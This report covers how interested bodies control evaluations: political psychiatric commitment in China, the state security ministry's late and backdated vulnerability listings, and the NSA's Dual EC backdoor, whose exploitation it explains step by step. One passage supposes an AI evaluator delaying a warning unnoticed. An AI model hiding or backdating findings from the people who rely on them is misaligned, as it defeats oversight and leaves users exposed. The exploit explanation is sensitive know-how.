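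Lee argued in a letter to a British journal that qigong, the exercises that Falun Gong followers practise, can set off a genuine mental disorder. Lyons and Munro (2002), in *Dissent as a symptom*, did not dispute that the disorder exists, but replied that Lee's patients had apparently come to hospital voluntarily, while police had first arrested the Falun Gong followers, usually to stop them protesting. Chinese psychiatrists also gave many of those followers a different diagnosis, "evil cult-related mental disorder", which was not in China's own official classification.

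Stone later changed his mind about part of this. He and three student assistants went through hundreds of reports from Falun Gong followers, and he also read reviews of disputed cases by the Chinese Society of Psychiatrists, the profession's national body. Some doctors had treated a follower's belief that a wheel was turning in his abdomen as proof of psychosis, though this is a standard teaching of the movement. In *The Plight of the Falun Gong* (2004), Stone concluded that provincial authorities had used psychiatric hospitals to deal with stubborn followers, and that some psychiatrists had at least acquiesced in what he now called systematic abuse. He still considered Munro's account of the Ankang too flawed to use as evidence.

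After a trip to Beijing, Stone (2005), in *The China Psychiatry Crisis*, reported contrary testimony. Bin Xie, a leading forensic psychiatrist in Shanghai, told Stone that he had never been asked to assess a political dissident in eight years of consultations. This is compatible with either account, because Xie was one doctor in one city and his eight years began around 1997, when political cases were already rare even by Munro's figures.

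By 2004 the opponents agreed that the missing evidence was an examination of the detainees by outside doctors. Lyons and Munro wanted China to allow one. Stone thought it was the only way to prove or disprove the allegations, but doubted that China would ever permit it.

### The visit that China cancelled

The World Psychiatric Association (WPA), a federation of national societies from 119 countries, was the body best placed to question the diagnoses. Its Madrid Declaration of 1996 forbids political diagnosis, and it can expel a member society that refuses to cooperate with an investigation. Britain's Royal College of Psychiatrists called for a fact-finding visit in July 2001. At the WPA's congress in Yokohama in August 2002, members voted to send a delegation to China.

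According to ChinaFile, the Chinese government's information office told a press conference that October that claims of psychiatric persecution were a "vicious slander". A Foreign Ministry spokesman said he had not heard of any request for a visit, although the WPA's president had met a deputy health minister in Beijing early that year. The WPA's leaders narrowed the request, saying they would concentrate on Falun Gong, which would have left out most of the dissidents in Munro's research. Kleinman, one of Munro's critics, predicted that the authorities would not allow any visits to the Ankang.

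In January 2004, after meeting the Chinese society and a vice minister of health in Beijing, the WPA announced that China would accept an independent investigation. The WPA appointed a task force that included Stone, which met in London in March and sent a detailed plan for the visit. Its members wanted to interview Falun Gong followers, their families and the psychiatrists who had treated them, and to read the medical records. The Chinese society rejected the plan in late March, days before the task force was due to arrive. Human Rights Watch cites a report that the government insisted on the rejection because the visit was to be "more investigative than educational".

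Stone thought the WPA had mistakenly believed that a vice minister of health could decide such a question. Neither the health ministry nor the Chinese society ran the Ankang hospitals, so the WPA was negotiating with people who had no power to open them to outsiders.

Stone then drafted a compromise, which the two sides discussed in New York on 4 May 2004. He asked the Chinese society to admit that psychiatrists had misdiagnosed and wrongly medicated Falun Gong followers, and to review the records of disputed cases with the WPA. The society agreed in principle. A WPA officer suggested holding the joint review at an educational meeting, which Stone and six other foreign experts attended in Beijing in February 2005. The Chinese participants acknowledged mistakes but did not give enough detail to explain how Falun Gong followers had ended up in hospital. According to WPA documents that the Los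 Angeles Times obtained, the society also gave "every assurance" that its members had taken no part in systematic political misuse.

That assurance was weak evidence because nobody outside China had been able to check it. Human Rights Watch complained that the WPA had given up on an investigation without any of its officials visiting an Ankang. Stone denied that there had been a secret deal, and said that the material the task force had reviewed did not justify concluding that there was no systematic abuse. The WPA took no disciplinary action. Human Rights Watch reports that WPA leaders described the problem as "solely a Falungong issue", which the cases of dissidents and petitioners contradict.

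### How the Soviet case differed

The WPA had once taken a harder line with the Soviet Union, though it acted slowly. In 1971 the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky sent it documents on Soviet abuses, and the Soviet psychiatric society threatened to leave. The WPA did nothing about the abuses until members debated them at its 1977 congress. The Soviet society resigned in 1983, when it was likely to be expelled, and the WPA readmitted it on conditions in 1989. *In Two Minds about Soviet Psychiatry* (Cohen, 1989) describes the argument in the week before the readmission vote, when sceptics wanted better safeguards before the WPA made the Soviets respectable again. Soviet psychiatrists admitted the abuses at about the time of their return.

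*Ending political abuse of psychiatry* (van Voren, 2016) argues that losing face helped to end the Soviet practice. Robert van Voren took part in the campaign and heads the Global Initiative on Psychiatry, a Dutch-based group that opposes such abuse. He adds that isolation did little harm to ordinary Soviet psychiatrists, who had no access to foreign colleagues anyway. It is hard to know how much the pressure achieved, because the Soviet admission also came after Mikhail Gorbachev had begun his political reforms, and a reforming government had its own reasons to give up the practice.

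In 2004 some psychiatrists wanted the WPA to use the same threat of expulsion against China. *Falun Gong*, a letter in Psychiatric News, argued from the Soviet experience that nobody could punish the Chinese state without also punishing Chinese psychiatry, and that the WPA should expel the Chinese society if it failed to meet the Yokohama demands. Stone objected that the society had no power to meet them, so expulsion would end a useful collaboration without opening the hospitals. Van Voren came to favour more contact, with training in ethics and translated textbooks, since Chinese psychiatrists could now learn from abroad. That might help doctors who don't know that a diagnosis is unsound, but it offers much less to those who know and are afraid to refuse the police.

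### Wang Wanxing's second diagnosis

The WPA never examined an Ankang patient, but two Dutch specialists examined Wang Wanxing, the dissident whom police flew to Germany in August 2005. He was the first political inmate known to have left China after release from an Ankang. His departure allowed an independent re-examination, meaning a second assessment of the same subject by someone the host agency does not employ or direct.

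Police had first arrested Wang, a worker, in the mid-1970s. In June 1992 he unfurled a protest banner on the eve of the third anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings, and the Beijing Ankang then admitted him with a diagnosis of paranoia. He told Human Rights Watch that he spent his first seven years on a general ward of 50 to 70 patients. After a brief release in 1999, staff kept him for the last five years on a ward where most patients had committed murder, and he often stayed awake all night for fear of attack. Nurses gave him chlorpromazine, an antipsychotic, three times a day. He learned to hide the tablets in his mouth and throw them away, apart from a few he saved to help him sleep.

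Wang also described two deaths. One patient died of a heart attack while staff were punishing him with electric acupuncture. Another, a petitioner on hunger strike, choked to death when nurses ordered other inmates to pour liquid food into his mouth, and Wang learned that staff had recorded this death as a heart attack too. Nobody outside the hospital investigated. If Wang was right, the hospital's doctors falsified a cause of death, which is much easier to determine than whether someone has paranoia.

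His own treatment was comparatively mild, because staff apparently feared publicity. Several Western governments and a United Nations investigator had asked about him, and German diplomacy helped secure his release. He spoke to reporters within three months, although he said an official had warned him as he left that if he ever spoke about the hospital, "we'll come and bring you back here again".

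At Wang's request, van Voren's group arranged for him to be re-examined in Germany on 3 and 4 January 2006. The examiners were B.C.M. Raes, a professor of forensic psychiatry at two Dutch universities, and B.B. van der Meer, a clinical psychologist who had long worked with mentally disturbed offenders in a high-security hospital. The Los Angeles Times mistakenly called both of them psychiatrists. They found no depression, psychosis or organic disorder, and concluded that Wang had not needed admission to any psychiatric facility. Human Rights Watch reports that Wang responded, "It's justice at last".

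This result should be treated with care because a campaigning organisation commissioned the examination and the examiners saw Wang only in 2006. They had not met him in 1992, so their statement that there had never been grounds to hold him is an inference. The Ankang's doctors could not easily attribute the finding to recovery, because they had recorded just before his release that his delusions had not noticeably improved. Less than five months later, two outsiders found no delusions. Wang had also been throwing away most of his medication for years, so the drugs are unlikely to have been concealing an illness.

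The examination is therefore strong evidence against the hospital's last assessment of Wang and weaker evidence about the one in 1992. It cannot show how many other political inmates were sane. Wang was probably the best-known of them, and he got out because foreign governments knew about him. Most of the others remained anonymous, and no outside doctor has examined them.

### What the 2013 reforms changed

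Before China's Mental Health Law came into force on 1 May 2013, the rules on commitment varied from city to city. Under measures Tianjin amended in 2010, police could commit a mentally ill person for seriously disrupting the work of Party or government offices. The Ankang itself arranged the psychiatric assessment and approved any discharge. Xi'an's 2011 rules were more protective. They required regular assessments and allowed patients to challenge their commitment through an official review or a lawsuit, although police still made the decision to commit.

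The new law let patients facing involuntary commitment seek an independent review and required a way to appeal. The human rights group Dui Hua welcomed this but pointed out that the law exempted Ankang hospitals from many of its provisions. The law governed civil commitment, the route into ordinary hospitals. Commitment after a serious offence, the Ankang hospitals' official purpose, came under a new chapter of the Criminal Procedure Law that had taken effect on 1 January 2013.

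On paper, that chapter was a large improvement. The police could no longer commit an offender themselves. They had to send a written recommendation to the prosecutors, who could apply to a court, and only the court could order compulsory treatment. The patient had a right to a lawyer and could ask a higher court to reconsider. The chapter applied only to people who had committed violent acts and might endanger society again. If followed faithfully, that limit would have excluded nearly everyone the police had detained for slogans, leaflets or petitions.

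The law left two loopholes for the police. Before the court ruled, they could place a person who had behaved violently under "temporary" protective measures, for which the law set no time limit. The institution holding a patient was also responsible for regularly assessing his progress, so in an Ankang the assessments were done by doctors who worked for the police.

### The move to ordinary wards

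Safeguard Defenders tested how the reforms had worked by collecting 144 cases of politically motivated commitment between 2015 and 2021, involving 99 people and 109 named hospitals. More than 80% of the victims were petitioners. Police or other officials initiated the commitment in 89% of the cases where the records showed who had done so. None of the 99 people reported a court review. The law requires a psychiatric evaluation before admission, but nobody had carried one out in two-thirds of the 102 cases with information about evaluations.

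Only four of the 144 cases took place in an actual Ankang, although Safeguard Defenders uses the name for any hospital that holds people for political reasons. The others were in hospitals under the health or civil affairs authorities, or on the psychiatric wards of general hospitals.

The sample has serious limits. Most of it comes from interviews posted online by a Chinese rights group, Civil Rights and Livelihood Watch, so it over-represents people who got out or whose families were willing to talk, and people still inside closed police hospitals are much less likely to appear. The number of cases fell after 2018, perhaps only because documenting them had become more dangerous. Safeguard Defenders did not examine anyone either, though it found no sign in its material that the victims had a history of severe mental illness or violence. The study is good evidence that the practice survived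 the reforms and was widespread, but it is a weak basis for estimating how common the practice was or what share of victims were held in police hospitals.

It also doesn't prove that police moved dissidents out of the Ankang after 2013. Only about 25 of China's 1,650 psychiatric institutions in 2015 were police hospitals, so they would account for a small share of cases if officers used whichever ward was nearest. Police had also used ordinary hospitals well before the reforms. Around 2000, Cao Maobing tried to organise a trade union at a silk factory. The day after he spoke to Western reporters, he was in a psychiatric hospital in Yancheng, where he stayed for six months.

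Many doctors who treated ordinary patients in hospitals not run by the police also admitted people whom the police had sent. Lv Qianrong, an activist from Anhui, said that doctors at a hospital in Changzhou told him in 2018 that their tests had found no mental illness. They kept him for nine weeks anyway, because the police had ordered his admission and would have to approve his release. All this counts against the idea that the abuse arose mainly because the police kept their psychiatrists in closed institutions, away from colleagues who would have objected.

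Money also mattered. Stone returned from Beijing in 2005 convinced that China's underfunded hospitals cared more about filling beds than about ideology. Deng Fuquan, a disabled former soldier whom police committed in 2019 while he was petitioning for his pension, said that his hospital refused to discharge him even after the police had agreed, because it wanted the income. *Moral Career of Outmates*, by the historian Harry Yi-Jui Wu, draws on archives and interviews with psychiatrists, lawyers and former patients. According to Wu, some people regard unjustified admissions as psychiatric abuse and others as the result of poor regulation. Deng's account fits both descriptions, since police committed him while he was petitioning and the hospital then kept him for the income.

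Separation probably made the abuse harder to detect. In 2003 Munro could give details of only a few political detainees in Chinese asylums, apart from the Falun Gong cases. Safeguard Defenders could name 109 hospitals, partly because people left ordinary wards and talked about what the doctors had told them. The CECC recorded that Wang, after his release, asked the government to hand the Ankang hospitals over to psychiatric professionals and open them to outside inspection. The first reform would not have freed Lv unless his doctors could also refuse a police order, because they were already psychiatric professionals in an ordinary hospital in Changzhou.

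## China's vulnerability database, run by the Ministry of State Security

The Ankang doctors worked for the police. China's civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security, also has an evaluator, the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. The Center tests technology for security flaws and runs a public catalogue of them, the China National Vulnerability Database of Information Security (CNNVD). Outsiders could check this catalogue without access to the ministry, because every entry is dated and the United States keeps a similar catalogue.

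### Why an intelligence service would publish late

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program's code that attackers can exploit, for example to read private files or take control of a computer. When the program's maker learns of a flaw, it usually writes a fix, called a patch, which protects anyone who installs it. A vulnerability database lists known flaws, how serious they are and where users can find the patches.

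Government hackers need flaws that their targets haven't fixed. In *Sleight of hand*, a report for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) point out that patches soon make old flaws useless, so an intelligence service needs a steady supply of new ones. If the service also controls a vulnerability database, publishing a flaw late can give its analysts time to decide whether the flaw is worth using, and let its hackers keep using it against people who are waiting for the database to warn them.

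The Center can't keep a flaw secret once someone has disclosed it elsewhere, so a late entry mostly harms people in China who rely on CNNVD. The Center's public job is to warn those people quickly, but the ministry spies at home as well as abroad and may benefit when some of them stay unprotected. According to Recorded Future (2017), a commercial security firm, the Center also supports the national security reviews that China's 2017 Cybersecurity Law introduced. The Center could learn about weaknesses in foreign companies' products from those reviews.

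The evidence that the ministry runs the Center is good. Cary and Del Rosso cite a 2015 academic volume on Chinese cybersecurity that links the two, and they place CNNVD under the ministry's 13th Bureau. Recorded Future found that CNNVD and the Center shared a telephone number and a floor of the same building, and that people reporting flaws to CNNVD wrote to an email address at the Center.

### Measuring the delay

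Recorded Future's *The Dragon Is Winning* (2017) covers 17,940 vulnerabilities that became public between September 2015 and September 2017 and later appeared in both the Chinese database, CNNVD, and the US National Vulnerability Database. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, runs the US database. For each vulnerability, the firm counted the days from its first mention on the web to its listing in each database. Recorded Future sells alerts about new vulnerabilities, so it gains if customers lose faith in free government databases. But it explained its method, and anyone with the same data could repeat the work.

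| Days from first public mention to listing | Chinese database | US database |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 13 | 33 |
| Time to list 75% of the flaws | 6 | 20 |
| Time to list 90% of the flaws | 18 | 92 |

The Chinese database was much faster because its staff collected reports from across the web, while the US database waited for companies to submit them. In a specialist's reply, *Thoughts about CNNVD vs US NVD*, Jericho (2017) largely confirmed this but argued that neither database was good enough to protect a network.

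A month later, Recorded Future's *China's Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications* examined 268 outliers, about 1.5% of the total, that the US database had listed within six days and CNNVD had taken more than 28 days to list. Most of these delays lasted four to seven weeks, but 15% lasted more than 120 days. About 43% of the outliers were high-severity, compared with about a third of all flaws. Across the whole sample, CNNVD took three days longer on average to list high-severity flaws than less serious ones, while the US database listed the most serious ones fastest. The firm concluded that the ministry probably assessed serious flaws for use in its own operations before the Center published them.

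Two cases made the suspicion more concrete. In April 2017 Microsoft patched a flaw in its Office software, and CNNVD took 57 days to list it. During those weeks, security researchers reported that a suspected Chinese hacking group was using the flaw against analysts at Russian and Central Asian financial firms. CNNVD's entry contained less information than the American database's, so extra analysis doesn't explain the delay. The longest delay, 236 days, concerned software on Android phones that secretly sent users' text messages and call logs to a server in China.

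Differences in delay within a single batch are harder to explain innocently. On 5 April 2017 the equipment maker Cisco announced a batch of flaws, and the US database listed them all within two days. CNNVD listed the low-severity ones after 42 days and the medium- and high-severity ones after 148. The firm found two similar batches, one from Microsoft and one from an Android security bulletin.

Some of the statistics are weaker than they look. The firm chose its outliers partly because the US database had listed them quickly, and that database listed serious flaws fastest. The sample would therefore have contained a higher share of serious flaws than average even if the Center had treated every flaw alike.

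The firm also studied 32 flaws that Chinese hacking groups had exploited. The US database had listed 31 of them (97%) before CNNVD did, although it normally came first only about half the time. But the firm found that the US database had also been first for 11 of 13 flaws (85%) exploited by the Equation Group, hackers associated with the US National Security Agency (NSA). The Chinese ministry had good reason to warn Chinese users about those flaws. A likelier explanation for both figures than deliberate delay is that software makers often coordinate announcements of important flaws with the US database, which then lists them at once. In such cases CNNVD usually ran a day behind, according to the firm's earlier study.

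### The altered dates

In February 2018 Recorded Future rechecked its two main examples and found that their publication dates had changed. The Office flaw's date had changed from 7 June 2017 to 13 April, one day after the American listing. The phone flaw's date had changed from 6 September to 13 January, the same day as the American listing. Recorded Future's *China Altered Public Vulnerability Data to Conceal MSS Influence* reports that the Center had changed the dates of 267 of the 268 outliers, by an average of 57 days. The firm then identified 75 more outliers from the two months before its November study appeared. The Center had backdated 72 of them, although the firm had never published a list of them.

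The firm treated this as tacit confirmation that the ministry was holding back flaws for its hackers. The changes are strong evidence of a cover-up, but they don't show what the Center was covering up, since officials embarrassed by slow work might have done the same. A routine correction of the whole database is unlikely, because the firm found no altered dates in the ordinary entries it checked, though it didn't check all of them and its report doesn't say how many it did.

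Backdating can also shift blame onto the people the database failed to warn. Suppose hackers used the Office flaw in mid-May 2017 to break into a company that relied on CNNVD. The company had received no warning, but an investigator who read the altered entry would conclude that it had ignored one for a month. Chinese law can hold companies responsible for security incidents, so the investigator's mistake could cost the company money.

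This kind of bias is hard to notice because a late finding can still be accurate. Anyone who tested the listed flaws would have found that they were real. Recorded Future detected the pattern only because another country's database listed the same flaws, under the same reference numbers, with its own dates. The company could prove that the Chinese dates were later altered only because it had kept the originals. The Ankang diagnoses could not be compared with an independent assessment until foreign specialists examined Wang Wanxing. An AI evaluator could delay a warning in the same way, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice unless they knew when it had tested the model or another body had tested the same one.

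The firm's explanation has limited independent support. Cary and Del Rosso accept it, but they did not repeat the analysis. They add that the monthly reports on CNNVD's website go back only to November 2017, the month of the firm's study, and conclude that the ministry wiped the older data.

*Red Vulns Rising*, Edwards's early 2026 study for the security company Bitsight, found that CNNVD's dates were within a week of those on the main international list of vulnerabilities 84% of the time. Because Edwards used the dates now in the database, this figure may include some that the Center altered. He also found plainly wrong dates, apparently because staff had typed them in by hand, and no easily accessible log of changes. Careless typing is unlikely to have moved the dates of 339 of the 343 outliers closer to the American ones, though it could explain scattered errors. Edwards says CNNVD was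 built to feed China's offensive capabilities, but he thinks that current publishing practice in China aims mainly to protect the Chinese public.

The academic evidence is only indirect. In *A Comparative Analysis of NVD, JVNDB and CNVD*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a different Chinese database, the China National Vulnerability Database (CNVD). For most shared entries, the US database published several days before CNVD. The average dates suggested the opposite because a few extreme cases had distorted them. Recorded Future's averages of 13 and 33 days could be distorted in the same way, although the firm's other measures of speed show the same gap.

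### The 48-hour rule

The delay studies covered only flaws that were already public somewhere. In 2021 the Chinese government issued a rule giving itself early access to unpublished flaws. The industry ministry, the internet regulator and the Ministry of Public Security issued the rule jointly, and it took effect on 1 September that year. Mok (2021) summarises it in *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*.

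According to Cary and Del Rosso, companies doing business in China must report vulnerabilities in their products, or in products they use, to the industry ministry within 48 hours of discovering them. Researchers may not publish details before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry. They also may not exaggerate a flaw's severity or release code that demonstrates an attack. In the United States, researchers and companies decide for themselves whether to report a flaw and to whom.

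In the law firm Han Kun's summary of the rule, the Ministry of State Security has no supervisory role, but reports can still reach it indirectly. The industry ministry must share them with the police ministry and with China's national computer emergency response team. According to Cary and Del Rosso, the response team runs CNVD and gives partner organisations access to the reports. Those partners include the Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security's 13th Bureau, which oversees CNNVD. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) states that the ministry uses vulnerabilities submitted to the government in its cyberespionage.

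The authorities appear to have punished at least one company for slow reporting. Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) reports that the industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba for six months. Alibaba had apparently failed to report a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, promptly and directly to the ministry. It is unclear whether officials relied on the new rule or on a clause in Alibaba's contract.

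The Ministry of State Security also collects flaws directly through CNNVD. Its programme for supporting companies grew from 15 members in 2016 to 151 in 2023. A company in the top tier must employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. Cary and Del Rosso added up all members' quotas and concluded that the ministry receives at least 1,955 flaws a year. Yet they could trace every flaw in CNNVD to information already public elsewhere, and the entries don't credit the companies. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the database what the companies submitted or how long the ministry kept it.

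The rule's effects are harder to show. CNVD published a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso take the drop as a sign that the industry ministry was not passing reports on to the systems' makers, whose patches would have allowed the database to publish the flaws. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more zero-days, flaws that have no patch yet, and thought the rule was a likely cause.

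Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* reports a later fall in the number of zero-days that observers linked to China, from twelve in 2023 to five in 2024. The firm suggests that China is saving its best flaws for a crisis, but admits that investigators may have missed some attacks. Attack counts cannot show whether China is stockpiling flaws if a rise and a fall both count as evidence that it is. Outsiders also cannot repeat the 2017 comparison for these flaws, because no other country has a dated record of a flaw that only the Chinese government has received.

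### Who tests AI models in China

No reliable public source shows that the Center or another Chinese intelligence or police body evaluates AI models. The industry ministry's work on AI safety testing is better documented. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that one of the ministry's research centres had begun recruiting companies and experts to build a set of safety tests for AI models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the same ministry, also runs AI safety assessments. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (ChinAI) reports that CAICT has invited Chinese companies to register for this year's first round.

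Both institutions also help oversee the platform through which the industry ministry collects vulnerability reports under the 48-hour rule. Some of China's civilian AI testers therefore belong to organisations that help oversee a reporting system the Ministry of State Security can draw on, though this doesn't show that either institution passes AI test results to the intelligence service.

The ministry is interested in what AI models can do. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that the ministry's head, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber marked a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. He worried that such models could find vulnerabilities much faster and help attackers turn them into weapons.

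## The NSA's role in a flawed US encryption standard

NIST, the civilian agency that runs the US vulnerability database, also writes the encryption standards that federal agencies must use and that many companies around the world adopt voluntarily. In 2006 NIST published a standard that included Dual_EC_DRBG ("Dual EC"), a random-number generator supplied by the NSA. Anyone who knew a certain secret number could predict the generator's output, and the NSA was in a position to know that number.

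The NSA has two missions that can conflict. It protects US government communications, which requires strong encryption, and it intercepts other people's communications, which is easier if their encryption has a weakness only the NSA knows about. The law requires NIST to consult the agency. The Data Encryption Standard of the 1970s shows how both missions can affect a standard. The NSA suggested changes to the cipher's internal tables without explaining them. Outsiders suspected sabotage but eventually concluded that the changes protected the cipher against an attack that academics had not yet discovered. The NSA also argued for cutting the key from 64 bits to 56, which left an attacker with 256 times fewer keys to try. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, knew of no technical justification for the cut. He was one of the experts who contributed to *NIST Cryptographic Standards and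 Guidelines Development Process* (2014), the outside review by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology that followed the Dual EC affair.

### How someone could predict the generator

Encryption depends on numbers that an eavesdropper can't guess. A computer collects a little true randomness and uses a formula, called a pseudorandom number generator, to produce a long supply of numbers from it. The generator keeps a secret number, called its state, and uses it to calculate each output and then the next state. Programs send some outputs openly over the network, for example to label a new connection, and use others as secret keys. An eavesdropper who can work out the state from a public output can calculate the keys that follow.

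Dual EC makes these calculations with two fixed public values, P and Q. To illustrate the weakness with ordinary multiplication, suppose Q is 10, P is 70 and the secret state is 5. The generator multiplies the state by Q to get its output, 50, and by P to get its next state, 350. An eavesdropper who knows that P is 7 times Q can multiply the output by 7 to get the next state, 350, without learning that the current state was 5.

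With ordinary numbers, anyone could find the 7 by dividing 70 by 10. In Dual EC, P and Q are points on an elliptic curve, a set of pairs (x, y) that satisfy a certain equation. There is a rule for adding two points to get a third, and multiplying a point by a whole number means adding it to itself that many times. Computers can do this multiplication quickly, but nobody knows a practical way to work backward from the result to the whole number on a curve as large as the ones in the standard.

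Write x(A) for the x-coordinate of a point A. From a state s, the generator produces the output r = x(sQ) and the next state x(sP). An attacker who knows the number d for which P = dQ can proceed as follows:

1. Use the curve's equation to recover the point R = sQ from its x-coordinate, r. Two points fit, but both lead to the same answer.
2. Multiply R by d. This gives dR = d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.
3. Take the x-coordinate of sP, which is the generator's next state.

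In the smallest version, the generator outputs all but 16 of the 256 bits of r. The attacker therefore has to try at most 65,536 possibilities, which takes a computer very little time.

The Microsoft cryptographers Shumow and Ferguson, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, pointed out that such a number must exist for any choice of P and Q on these curves. The important question is whether anyone knows it. A designer who picks d first and uses it to calculate one point from the other will know it. A designer can avoid this by deriving Q from published text with a scrambling function, which lets outsiders repeat the calculation. NIST's standard did not explain where Q came from.

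### How Dual EC became a standard

The fullest history is *Dual EC*, by the cryptographers Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015). NIST and the NSA both took part in X9, a US financial-industry standards committee that added the Dual EC generator to a draft in 2003. That year the US delegation to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) objected to a nearly finished international standard, which 19 of the 24 voting countries had approved. The delegation offered a 153-page replacement that included Dual EC, and ISO published a standard containing the generator in 2005.

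In October 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked Don Johnson where Q came from. Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop, replied that it was essentially the public key for "some random private key". Whoever held that private key could predict the generator's output. Johnson added that there was another way to generate Q, but that the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey later said he hadn't seen why this mattered.

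Other people on the committee did see the attack. Two cryptographers connected with Certicom, a Canadian company, described it in a patent application in January 2005, and Ferguson reported it to the committee the same year. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for certification. NIST added an appendix on how to generate new points but advised users against doing so, and its testing programme certified only products that used the NSA's points.

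In March 2006 the Norwegian cryptographer Kristian Gjøsteen showed that the generator's output was biased. Two researchers in Eindhoven improved on his attack in May and called Dual EC insecure. NIST could have reduced the bias by dropping many more bits from each output. That would also have closed the back door, because each missing bit doubles the number of possibilities an attacker must try. According to Felten, the NSA said the fix was unnecessary and NIST accepted this. NIST published the standard in June 2006 with Dual EC as one of four approved generators and did not reduce its bias.

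### From the 2007 warning to withdrawal

Shumow and Ferguson presented the attack at a major cryptography conference in August 2007. Three months later, in *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG*, the security expert Schneier (2007) advised readers not to use the generator "under any circumstances". He saw no engineering reason to include it in the standard, since it was very slow and products can easily switch random-number generators. NIST replied to him that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, or ever would, and kept Dual EC in the standard.

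The cr.yp.to blog (2014) counted 73 certificates that NIST issued between July 2008 and March 2014 for products containing Dual EC. NIST's programme also certified a version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in which Dual EC failed its self-test every time. A certificate therefore did not guarantee that the generator was safe or even that it worked.

Dual_EC_DRBG was the default random number generator in BSAFE, a library that RSA Security sold to other software developers. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made it the default. Most cryptographers had assumed that nobody used the generator. MIT Technology Review's *NSA Leak Leaves Crypto Math Intact but Highlights Known Workarounds* (2013) cited several experts who said it had always been too slow for wide use. One of them said that if the NSA had planted the flaw, the attempt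 was "unsubtle and poorly targeted."

By then NIST had changed course. On 5 September 2013 several news organisations published reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. ProPublica's *Revealed* described a secret NSA programme that included efforts to weaken encryption standards. Within days NIST recommended that people stop using Dual EC, and in April 2014 it removed the generator from its draft of a revised standard.

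### What is proved and what is inferred

Anyone who knows d can provably predict the generator's output. Bernstein and colleagues, working with other researchers, also showed that the attack works on TLS, the encryption that protects web traffic. They didn't know the NSA's value of d, so they replaced P and Q in each library with points of their own. On a small computing cluster, they recovered the generator's state in under three seconds for one version of BSAFE, about an hour for another, and up to three hours for Microsoft's library. Richard George, a former technical director of the NSA's defensive branch, told a conference in May 2014 that nobody had managed such a demonstration, although the researchers had posted theirs the month before.

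NIST staff have confirmed that the NSA supplied the algorithm. Nobody has proved that the agency kept d, because no outsider has found the number and the NSA has never released it. The New York Times wrote in 2013 that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. But The Washington Times (2013) reported that the leaked documents did not name any of the systems the agency had tried to weaken.

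The circumstantial case is still strong. The NSA blocked a safer way of generating Q, opposed a fix that would have closed the back door, and reportedly paid a company to use the generator. In 2008 an NSA employee also co-wrote a proposal for TLS connections to reveal more random data. This would have cut the computation needed for the attack by a factor of about 65,000, and Bernstein and colleagues found no convincing security reason for it. Some of these acts could have innocent explanations. For example, the agency may have wanted to avoid replacing equipment. Its instruction to Johnson not to discuss the safer method is much harder to explain.

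The handling of Certicom's patent application is some evidence against a back door. The patent office sent the application to the Defense Department, the NSA's parent, which could have asked for a secrecy order. The department recommended against one in February 2006, and a clear description of the attack went online that July. An organisation guarding a back door would probably have wanted the attack kept secret, although the officials who handled the application may not have known about any back door.

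The denials do little to settle the matter. In Physics World's *Standards lab overlooked spy agency's cryptography back door, say scientists*, George said that the NSA had never tried to put a back door in a NIST algorithm. He said that the points P and Q were randomly generated and that the agency did not know how they were related. But he was repeating someone else's account of how the points were made. They could also be called "randomly generated" if someone had picked d at random, calculated the points from it and kept d.

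Michael Wertheimer, a former NSA research director, gave a more careful account in a mathematics journal in 2015. Threatpost's *NSA Official* quotes him calling the agency's continued support for Dual EC "regrettable" and saying the cost of replacing it had not been a good enough reason to keep it. In *The NSA, NIST and the AMS*, the mathematician Woit (2015) noted that Wertheimer seemed at first to claim the NSA had not known about the possible back door, but that a close reading did not support this impression.

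The experts who advised the 2014 review also disagreed. Felten thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a trapdoor, and Ronald Rivest of MIT was almost certain of it. Steven Lipner of Microsoft saw no clear signs that either NIST or the NSA had deliberately undermined the algorithm. The NSA cannot now prove its innocence, because nobody can show that they don't know a number. It could have avoided the suspicion only by generating the points publicly.

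### Why NIST deferred to the NSA

In February 2014, NIST's director asked the Visiting Committee, a standing group of outside advisers, to review the agency's methods. The committee recruited seven experts, including Felten, Rivest and Lipner. NIST answered their questions frankly, but its correspondence with the NSA needed NSA clearance, and nobody from the NSA attended the main meeting. The experts therefore relied largely on NIST's own account. One of them, the Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel, said he had too little information to decide whether NIST had been complicit.

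NIST's main weakness was a lack of expertise. According to Felten, nobody on its staff specialised in elliptic curves when it adopted Dual EC. In an internal draft, Kelsey wrote that he had reached "the limit of my competence" and asked whether "one of the NSA guys" or another specialist could check the text. NIST's staff concentrated on the generators they understood and trusted the NSA on Dual EC, which they didn't understand. They later told the reviewers that they had asked whether they thought Dual EC had a trapdoor, when they should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could have one.

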